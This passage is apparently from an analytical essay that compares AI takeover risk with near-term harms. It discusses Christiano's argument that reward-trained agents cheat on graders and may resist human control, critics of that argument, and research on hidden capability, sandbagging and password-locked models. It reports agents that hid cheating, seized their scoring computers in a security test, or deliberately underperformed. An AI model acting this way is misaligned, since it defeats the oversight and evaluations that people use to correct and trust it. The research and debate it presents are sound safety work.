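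Christiano's argument starts with how developers train AI agents. They set tasks, score the results and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is only a substitute for what the developers want, so if an agent can get full marks by altering the program that checks its work, training strengthens that behaviour. Developers can penalise cheating when they catch it, but this rewards anything that avoids the penalty, which may be honest work or better-hidden cheating. Christiano says that penalties sometimes lead agents to hide their cheating better, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

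The argument then moves from cheating to resisting people, because an agent that cheated to get its score could lose it if somebody notices. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's view that such systems might come to treat humans as the main obstacle, and would prefer people to be distracted or the systems they rely on to be compromised. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) makes the theoretical argument that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward if it can confidently do so, which requires blocking human control. A weak agent gains nothing from an attempt that will fail, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a strong agent would behave.

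In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computers that were scoring them. Christiano believes they followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, except that they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for full control.

AI systems would need far more ability than they have now to go from controlling one company's computers to controlling the whole world. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, expects that ability to come from AI that does AI research. He thinks fully automating this research could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once that happens, he argues, each improvement provides more and better researchers for the next, and within six months progress in algorithms might exceed everything since the Transformer, the nearly decade-old design behind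 modern language models. The resulting systems could have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and inventing weapons. They might start by controlling one company, then spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies.

AI systems might be difficult to switch off because people would disagree about what was happening. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's example of a government that takes drastic action to regain control. In his example, a person on the street could not tell whether AI had caused the crisis or whether the government or technology companies were abusing AI. Countries and firms that stopped using AI would also give up an advantage to rivals that kept using it.

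In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) outlined a route from misalignment to takeover, which he introduced to a workshop as "a little bit on the crazier end". By November 2026 he was presenting it as an urgent problem, and his risk estimates had risen within weeks. In his September statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. On a podcast published on 16 November, he described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His much-quoted comparison with a coin flip is about what would happen if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower because he does not expect them to do that.

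He warns each time that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model supports one and there are no similar past events from which to calculate one. He says one person might answer 10 percent and another 90.

Christiano changed his mind in the autumn mostly because of evidence about the speed of AI progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) lists some of it. On a test made of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 percent to about 40 percent in a year. Over two months, Christiano had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50 percent to about two-thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reached a similar conclusion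 after spending weeks with Anthropic's private data, but they could not publish what they had seen. This evidence makes the step to very powerful AI more credible, but it provides little evidence about whether such AI would try to take control. On that question, his case rests on the theory of rewards and a handful of incidents.

If his September figures are right, takeover is about five times as likely over three years as the disaster in the example, and its expected loss is up to 1.2 billion deaths. The figures also imply a rising hazard rate for takeover, from 4 percent in the first year to an average of about 5.9 percent in each of the next two. Takeover would then be the larger risk from the first year, in both probability and expected loss. But this depends on the example's invented 1 percent yearly chance of disaster. If that chance were 10 percent, the disaster would have a 27 percent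 chance of happening within three years and would again be more likely than takeover.

### Why critics call takeover undemonstrated

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis rejects the traditional argument that machines will improve themselves, become superintelligent and then turn out to have lethal goals. He finds that none of these things has happened in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. Experiments in self-improvement gave modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and people rather than models invented every major new design between 2023 and 2025. Progress depended on ever more money and hardware, which he regards as diminishing returns. He thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms people can already observe, such as lost jobs and the concentration of computing power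 in a few companies.

El Louadi also gives an ordinary explanation for behaviour that others find sinister. When a model confidently states falsehoods, he argues, it is completing patterns from incomplete data, not deceiving anyone. Models also tend to flatter their users, even when this makes them less accurate. He sees this as excessive deference, the opposite of the pursuit of power in takeover scenarios.

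Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites a smooth curve of falling error as a sign that no self-accelerating improvement has occurred. But he calculated the curve from the growth in computing power, using an established formula for how error falls as computing grows, so it would be smooth however the models actually performed. He also shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But the maximum score is 100 percent, which leaves less room for gains as models approach it. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also little evidence against a theory that predicts one only after machines can do the work of their designers.

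El Louadi's evidence also ends in November 2025, and there have been developments since. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano says the data are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months. Even that would not be sustained improvement without human direction, which El Louadi says nobody has seen. His central point still stands, since no one has observed the full sequence from training to takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, likewise warn against treating these possibilities as established forecasts.

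In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debates a more recent sceptic, the commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the Princeton computer scientist), who accepts nearly all the claims about AI's capability. Prakash Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market with many competitors keeps any one system from taking control of the future. He compares a single AI that grows without limit to a perpetual motion machine.

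Competition is an obstacle to any system trying to dominate, since rivals and customers can withhold money and hardware. It protects people less if many AI systems benefit from cooperating with one another, or if it pushes every firm to hand over more decisions. Narayanan's estimate of exactly zero also claims too much, because it would mean that no evidence could change his mind. If the true figure were even one in 100,000, takeover would still have the greater expected loss in the original example. Narayanan puts the chance that silicon replaces every human body by 2050 at 5 percent. He evidently doesn't count that as doom, so part of the disagreement is about what "doom" means.

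Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls the talk of agents going rogue an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. He does not dismiss the incidents, and finds it worrying that some agents impersonated people. His criticism is useful because "rogue" makes a failure of training or security sound like a machine's rebellion. But the argument about rewards does not assume that a machine has a will or a grudge. A chess program has neither, and still finds the moves that trap its opponent's king. Whether an AI system would choose actions that block human control depends on what its training has reinforced and what it can do. As Sienicki and Sienicki say, it does not follow that every capable system must seek power.

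The doubt about physical power is harder to answer. AI systems run on chips in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. Christiano replies that they could take over robots and infrastructure or persuade people to act for them, but this describes systems that don't exist yet. Thezvi thinks many people's views depend on whether a single incident could snowball beyond recovery, and doubts they believe it could. A security failure at one company is far from defeating an army. Christiano needs to show that this gap shrinks quickly once AI does its own research, and his evidence is forecasts and early signs of acceleration.

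The AI's motive may be the most uncertain step in the argument. An agent that wanted only a high score might seize the computer that does the scoring and then stop. Thezvi lists other harmless or milder endings, in which the agent holds back because of the risks or people notice before the damage is irreversible. The usual reply is that a stolen score is safe only if nobody can take it back, so an agent might keep gathering power to protect it. That is plausible for an agent that plans years ahead and cares about future rewards, but much less so for one that cares about nothing after the task ends. Cohen proposes making agents short-sighted in this way as a remedy, along with training systems to imitate humans or to be pessimistic about outcomes, but he warns that all three seem to make systems less capable. Developers in a race would therefore have a reason to avoid them.

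Each side also accuses the other of having something to gain. El Louadi thinks fear of extinction helps dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. Infobae repeats an observation from the news site Gizmodo that urgency helps some AI safety groups raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Such motives are a good reason to check a claim but don't show that it is false.

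Someone who cannot decide between the two sides can weight each estimate by its chance of being right. Suppose they give a 90 percent chance to the sceptics' view that the three-year risk is zero, and a 10 percent chance to Christiano's estimate of 15 percent. The combined probability of takeover is 1.5 percent, about half that of the disaster in the example, but the expected loss is still up to 120 million deaths. This result depends on treating the 15 percent estimate as a serious possibility, though not on a tiny probability.

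### When near-term harm makes takeover more likely

The calculation so far has treated the two risks as separate, but they may be connected. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive path to existential catastrophe, in which a very capable AI system abruptly overpowers humanity, from an accumulative one. On the accumulative path, smaller harms from AI reinforce one another and weaken institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of fraud and false news might leave so little trust in public authorities that people ignore their instructions during an engineered epidemic. The collapse could be as permanent as a takeover, even though no AI system would be in charge afterwards.

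Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a related argument about AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building. They suggest that such AI can act as an existential risk factor, something that may not be a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves humanity less able to respond. The usual example is war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. A race between countries to lead in AI can make international agreements harder and give developers reasons to neglect safety. Large technology firms can also resist the governments that are supposed to regulate them. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted news there and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

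The paper describes causal routes but does not measure how much risk they contribute. It also deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, so it cannot show whether today's AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. Its hypothesis is still enough to change how one should weigh takeover against near-term harm.

Suppose the probability of takeover over thirty years is 5 percent without a near-term disaster and 8 percent with one, perhaps because frightened governments hand emergency powers to AI systems they barely understand. The disaster has a 2.97 percent chance of happening, so its effect on takeover adds 0.0297 × 0.03 × 8 billion, or about 7 million expected deaths. That is about 240 times the 29,700 expected direct deaths. Preventing the disaster would therefore be worth far more than in the first calculation, and most of the benefit would come from making takeover less likely. Even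 if a disaster that killed a million people raised the probability of takeover by only 0.0125 percentage points, it would do as much expected harm through takeover as it did directly.

The total number of expected deaths does not always grow. If the 5 percent was an overall estimate that already allowed for disasters, takeover still accounts for 400 million expected deaths, and the link between near-term harm and takeover only shows that work on near-term harm could prevent some of them. The calculation is different for a lasting condition than for an event. If an arms race is already under way and raises the probability of takeover from 5 to 6 percent, the extra percentage point adds 80 million expected deaths, without being multiplied by the chance of a disaster.

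A disaster might also make takeover less likely by alarming people into stricter controls. If it lowered the probability of takeover by one percentage point, then by this calculation the chance of a disaster would save about 2.4 million expected lives, far more than the expected deaths from the disaster itself. Published incident reports and realistic tests could give the same warning without the deaths, so this doesn't justify letting a disaster happen. Whether a disaster raises or lowers the probability of takeover matters as much as the size of the effect, and nobody has measured either.

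Christiano's own argument includes such a link. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. An ordinary thief could exploit this control gap now. He worries about it mainly because a rival with the stolen methods could race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety. He thinks fixing it would take at least some months and possibly a year, and would reduce the risk of both theft and takeover.

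## Experiments and training records on what models can do beyond their test scores

Both arguments depend on how capable AI models already are, and an ordinary test score may be well below the best a model can do. Researchers can measure part of this gap by getting the same model to work in different ways and comparing its scores.

Let S(e) be a model's score on a task with elicitation method e, and let e₀ be the usual method. The latent capability that an experiment finds is

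L = max S(e) − S(e₀)

where the maximum covers every method the researchers tried. Nobody can try every possible method, so the true amount may be larger than L. It also depends on the budget. If further training counts as elicitation and money is no object, almost any ability is latent in almost any model, because someone could keep training the model until it had the ability. A measurement of latent capability therefore means little without its cost. Any user can try a better prompt in an afternoon, but few organisations can afford months of training in a large data centre.

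### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of techniques: giving a model tools, prompting it better, building software around it, having it write several answers and selecting one, and generating extra training data. The techniques' inventors had tested them on different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique.

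In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best one. Together they did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. For a given amount of text, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 175 ÷ 6, or 29.

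Most of the techniques in the 2023 review had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. If a model cost $100 million to train, a technique with a gain of 5 would make it perform as well on the relevant task as a model that cost $500 million, typically for less than $1 million more. Anyone who could download the model's weights could do the same without paying for the original training.

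Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on published papers, which mostly report techniques that worked, on tasks that suited those techniques. The unit also excludes the cost of running the model, which is high if the model has to write 100 answers to every question. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so a user who applied them today would probably gain less.

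A direct experiment soon gave less dramatic results. METR (2024) ran several agent harnesses on GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of GPT-4: the base model (trained only to predict text), the first public release, and the June 2023 update. The base model did poorly. OpenAI's further training between versions improved performance much more than METR's work on harnesses did. METR's tasks allowed only one submission, so it could not try some promising methods that let an agent submit an answer, get feedback and submit again.

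A test can easily underestimate a model because of details in its harness. When METR adapted a standard harness called ReAct, it had to add code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. Without these changes, performance was very poor, and an evaluator who skipped them might have attributed the low score to the model's lack of ability.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

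In most elicitation experiments, nobody knows how well the model can perform at its best. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves and then testing whether an elicitation method recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password.

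A natural measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that comes back:

R = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 10 percent without the password, 50 percent with it, and 46 percent after fine-tuning but still without the password, then fine-tuning has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, a recovery rate of 90 percent. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring the recovery rate to about 100 percent. Training on one task could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's attempts, often worked without demonstrations.

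In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) later made hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to use the hidden ability. Better prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) imitated a real inspection more closely. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that looked only at answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Tests that examined the models' internal workings were more promising but also fallible. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task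 consistently restored their full performance, while prompting was unreliable. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

These results are encouraging for developers who can retrain a model before testing it, but much less so for outsiders who can only prompt it. They also come from abilities that researchers locked with brief training, and a model that hid abilities to serve its own goals might hide them more thoroughly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several reasons why fine-tuning on demonstrations could fall short. A model might perform best with strategies that no human would use, so training it to copy people would hold it back. The training might need more examples than anyone has. Some future models might also learn abilities while working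 on a task, in ways that ordinary training cannot reproduce. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question.

The lack of demonstrations matters most for takeover risk. A system able to overpower people would have abilities beyond those of any human expert, so nobody could write the kind of correct example that worked so well in the auditing game. Developers would have to rely on grading the system's attempts, which helps only if it sometimes tries. If a model can recognise a test, its score is also a less certain upper bound on what it can do.

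### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In a striking recent case, a model that nobody had tampered with scored much higher under a different test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 percent with a provider adapter harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as a task gets longer.

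Both scores come from the same model on the same day, so the difference does not show improvement over time. If only the harness changed, it accounts for all 37.2 points, and L is at least 37.2 on this test. Anyone who saw only the standard score would have thought Astra was failing at more than a third of what the test measures.

It is less clear whether to credit the extra points to the model or to the harness. The same question arises when a person who forgets the early moves of a long game plays well with a notebook. The distinction doesn't matter for most questions about danger, since an attacker would use the model and the harness together, but it matters more for forecasting. The harness should help with other long tasks if it supplies a general form of memory, but it may not if OpenAI's features happen to suit puzzles of this kind. A gain of 37 points on puzzles therefore doesn't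 imply a similar gain at breaking into computers.

The comparison also can't show how much more ability is hidden, because 99.9 percent is almost the maximum score and a third, even better harness would score about the same. OpenAI knew what its own features could do, so the ability was hidden from people who relied on the standard harness but possibly not from the developer, which is less worrying than if nobody knew.

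### OpenAI's perplexity record

Experiments of this kind compare ways of using one finished model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared generations of the company's models. He reported how well each had learned to predict text before the training that turns it into a product. According to the post, pretraining on a very large body of text creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then elicits the latent ones. Pachocki wants developers to compare their base models by log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and possibly to agree on limits to it.

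A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A perfect predictor would score zero. If the score x uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, e^(−x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed portion of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

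| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model used for research mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems |
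| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token, the probability a model gives to a 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million.

The mathematics example is the most informative because OpenAI was already looking for this ability. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the solutions started to arrive when it switched to a model at about 0.76. Nobody had predicted that they would appear at that level. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear in OpenAI's next base models, at 0.68 to 0.70, and he concedes that OpenAI may not currently be testing for them.

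He also thinks that a similar breakthrough could occur in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027. Perplexity might then drop several times in quick succession, with new surprises each time, and developers would have less time to study one base model before the next arrived. He recognises that the analogy with mathematics is imperfect, because pretraining research relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power, but he argues that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

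Perplexity has weaknesses as a measure of ability. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the best possible score is above zero. Nobody knows how far above, so a small improvement could be a large step or a modest one. If the best possible score were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 48 percent of the avoidable error, and a further fall of only 0.07 would remove 44 percent of the remainder. If it were 0.2, the figures would be 21 and 13 percent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind don't consider a low score proof of accuracy. A model can predict a common mistake very well.

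### Whether later training revealed ability or created it

The training record bears on overhang mainly because OpenAI's models seem to have improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with little change in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reads the plot in Pachocki's post as showing little difference in pretraining between the two models, although they were almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. He writes that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

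Pachocki's text gives no figure for GPT-5.2, so the comparison is based on the plot. A footnote in the text does support the second part of Mowshowitz's reading. In it, OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026 and attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to automation.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives that model 155 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, and an earlier Epoch page, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives GPT-4 125.8. If the two models started from base models of similar quality, OpenAI gained about 29 points with hardly any improvement in the base model's predictions. There are two weak points in inferring a very large capability overhang from this gain. The inference is that most of the later ability was already present in GPT-4's base model in 2023 and that people needed almost three years to draw it out.

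The flat line itself may be misleading. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the plot may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer used 10 percent fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. Text that had been 1,000 tokens at 0.91 each, a total of 910, would become 900 tokens. A new model that also scored 0.91 per token would total only 819, equivalent to 0.82 per old token. The line would then look flat despite a bigger improvement than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The 10 percent is invented, but even a small uncorrected change could undermine the inference.

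Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, describes the same effect between companies, saying that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and so look better on this measure than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Performance on one company's code may also be a poor guide to what a base model has learned about biology or law.

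The inference also assumes that training after pretraining only reveals abilities the model already has. But reinforcement learning can create new ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no pretrained model to start from, and it learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given only the rules. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also creates new abilities in language models, and experiments from 2025 support both views.

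Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let base models and their reinforcement-trained versions try each problem many times. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). Training that raises its success rate from 1 to 50 percent makes the model far more useful, even though it could already solve the problem.

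In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks. Their models solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Reinforcement learning may therefore reveal existing ability at first and create new ability as it continues. Developers have been using increasing amounts of it. xAI appears to have used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it, whereas the fine-tuning in the 2023 review came to under 1 percent of training cost.

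The risk of misuse depends on how easily somebody else could have obtained the same result. A 1 percent success rate is valuable to an attacker who can check each attempt automatically, for example by seeing whether a program crashes, but of little use when every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. A criminal with a downloaded model could never have used an ability that requires reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, even if the ability was in some sense latent in the model.

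The safest conclusion is that OpenAI made its models much more capable between 2023 and 2025 without a comparable improvement on its own measure of pretraining. Some of that gain was overhang in the ordinary sense, because GPT-4 could already reason step by step to some extent, and doing so greatly improves a model's results without lowering its perplexity. Nobody has measured how much of the gain was overhang. The best test would be to apply current methods to GPT-4's base model and record the scores and the cost.

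### The LessWrong dispute about whether the overhang is growing

Before OpenAI published its perplexity record, people had already argued about this on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The author who started the argument was Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture. In *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, Alfour made a case in four steps:

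1. AI models have untapped capabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people now know it can do.
2. The best current models have many of them, because companies put much more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one.
3. This is dangerous, because many safety plans rely on tests to show when a model reaches a red line. If there is an overhang, its real abilities may already be far past the line by then.
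4. Safety plans do not allow for this, because people tend to treat what they do not know about as if it did not exist.

The most detailed reply accepted that some overhang exists but estimated that it had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning had brought out much of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. Models might still perform below their ability on messier tasks with no clear measure of success. One can roughly limit how far they fall short by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on these tasks as on those it had trained for.

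Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, but his main point was that people consistently underestimate it. He wrote that an hour of experimenting with prompts still brought large returns. Trusting today's tests would mean believing that today's evaluators are better at eliciting models' capabilities than engineers will be in two, five or ten years.

A more sceptical reader saw no substantial overhang and asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. In this reader's experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because they were not intelligent enough. A prompt written for one task also draws on the writer's intelligence, so not all of the improvement is due to the model. Alfour replied with a list of methods, including fine-tuning and better harnesses, but did not name a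 task. He argued that failing to think of an example proves little, since people three years earlier could not have listed today's uses either. That is a fair point about the limits of imagination, but it would apply equally to a model with no undiscovered abilities.

Others discussed how much harnesses matter. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67 percent on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, with only a basic command-line tool, against 74 percent with more support, which suggests that evaluators who use a simple harness miss little of what a model can do. Alfour countered that the existence of commercial coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code suggests that better harnesses are useful. Another reader thought that harnesses mattered more outside programming. When Anthropic put a model in charge of a small shop, the model made many mistakes, and the company attributed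 many of them to a lack of careful prompts and suitable business software. That reader guessed that developers had spent at least ten times as many hours on the harness for Claude Code as on those for such experiments. The reply was that models may be worse at running shops and using ordinary computer programs than at writing code.

The later Astra result supports the second view of harnesses. Better support raised scores by 7 points on the software tasks, where developers had already done a great deal of work, and by 37 points on unfamiliar puzzles. Latent capability may therefore be greatest in fields that developers have neglected because there is little money in them, and these fields include some dangerous activities.

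The commenter who thought the overhang was stable also considered spending far more on running a model, at least as much as a person would be paid to do the same work. This might make possible, 6 to 12 months early, what a later model could do cheaply. The commenter expected limited gains because GPT-5 was already fairly expensive to run at its highest setting. As another reader objected, even if existing spending is worthwhile, that doesn't show that spending more would gain little.

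Even a lead of 6 to 12 months would matter to the argument about lagging defences, because the adaptation buffer in the earlier example lasted only 5 months. A government or rich criminal group that could reach the capability 6 months before everybody else would have it before defenders had seen it. However, the estimate is one person's guess, and few attackers could afford to get the capability that early.

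One participant suggested that the overhang could grow because current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system and may become gradually less effective before then. People usually attribute a model's underperformance either to a harmless technical failure or to deliberate deception, which they assume someone would notice, but a gradual decline might fit neither description. The participant held this view tentatively, and the hidden-ability experiments are evidence against it for current models, because further training recovered nearly all of the hidden ability.

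OpenAI's record partly supports both sides. If Mowshowitz is right about the flat line, Alfour was right that GPT-4 had much room to improve in 2023, and the commenter was right that developers then used up much of it. But neither Alfour nor the commenter could know that base models would improve so sharply in 2026. Latent capability grows when pretraining adds potential faster than later training and new harnesses can exploit it, so it has probably increased again since the dispute. The increase may be small in mathematics and programming, where developers can immediately apply their existing methods to a new base model, and is likely to be larger where nobody trains or tests the models thoroughly.

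Biology may be one such field. Even the commenter who believed the overhang had not grown thought it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation work could make models much more helpful to someone building a biological weapon. If so, models with public weights are more dangerous than they seem, since anyone can do that work on them.

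## Trials of the harm that current models can do

Language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But making a pathogen would require handling living cells for weeks, and a written test shows little about how much a model would help with that. Similarly, a model that can break into a practice network might fail against a defended one, and a model that wins arguments in an experiment might persuade few people outside it. Researchers have run trials in biology, hacking and persuasion.

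### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone received goals without instructions and had to work out which materials to use. Together the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus itself was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

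The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. This shows no clear difference, but nine successes are too few to rule out a large one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate from 6.6 percent to less than 2 percent or raising it to 17 percent.

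Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but far fewer did. At the rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Partial progress is more informative because more people achieved it. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Chance could explain the gap in success rates, but that is less likely among people who attended nearly every session, whose success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

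After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 that includes 1, or no effect. Under their model, there is an 86 percent probability that AI helps at least a little. The estimated ratio for the three central tasks together was only 1.32, so the small advantage on each task did not appear to compound over the sequence. The researchers turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned. The interval's upper limit is the most useful part for judging danger. It implies that mid-2025 models probably didn't make a typical novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a task.

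There are two explanations for why models that beat experts on written tests helped beginners so little. The first is that the models lacked some of the necessary ability. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The second is that the beginners could not draw out the ability the models had. A beginner may not notice a wrong answer or ask a better question, as an expert would. Forty percent of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. Yet people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that more effort would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

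The trial gave novices eight weeks of unfiltered access, which is close to the long coaching that worried Amodei. The result favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected practical skill to remain a barrier, for an average novice with a mid-2025 model. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and would have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

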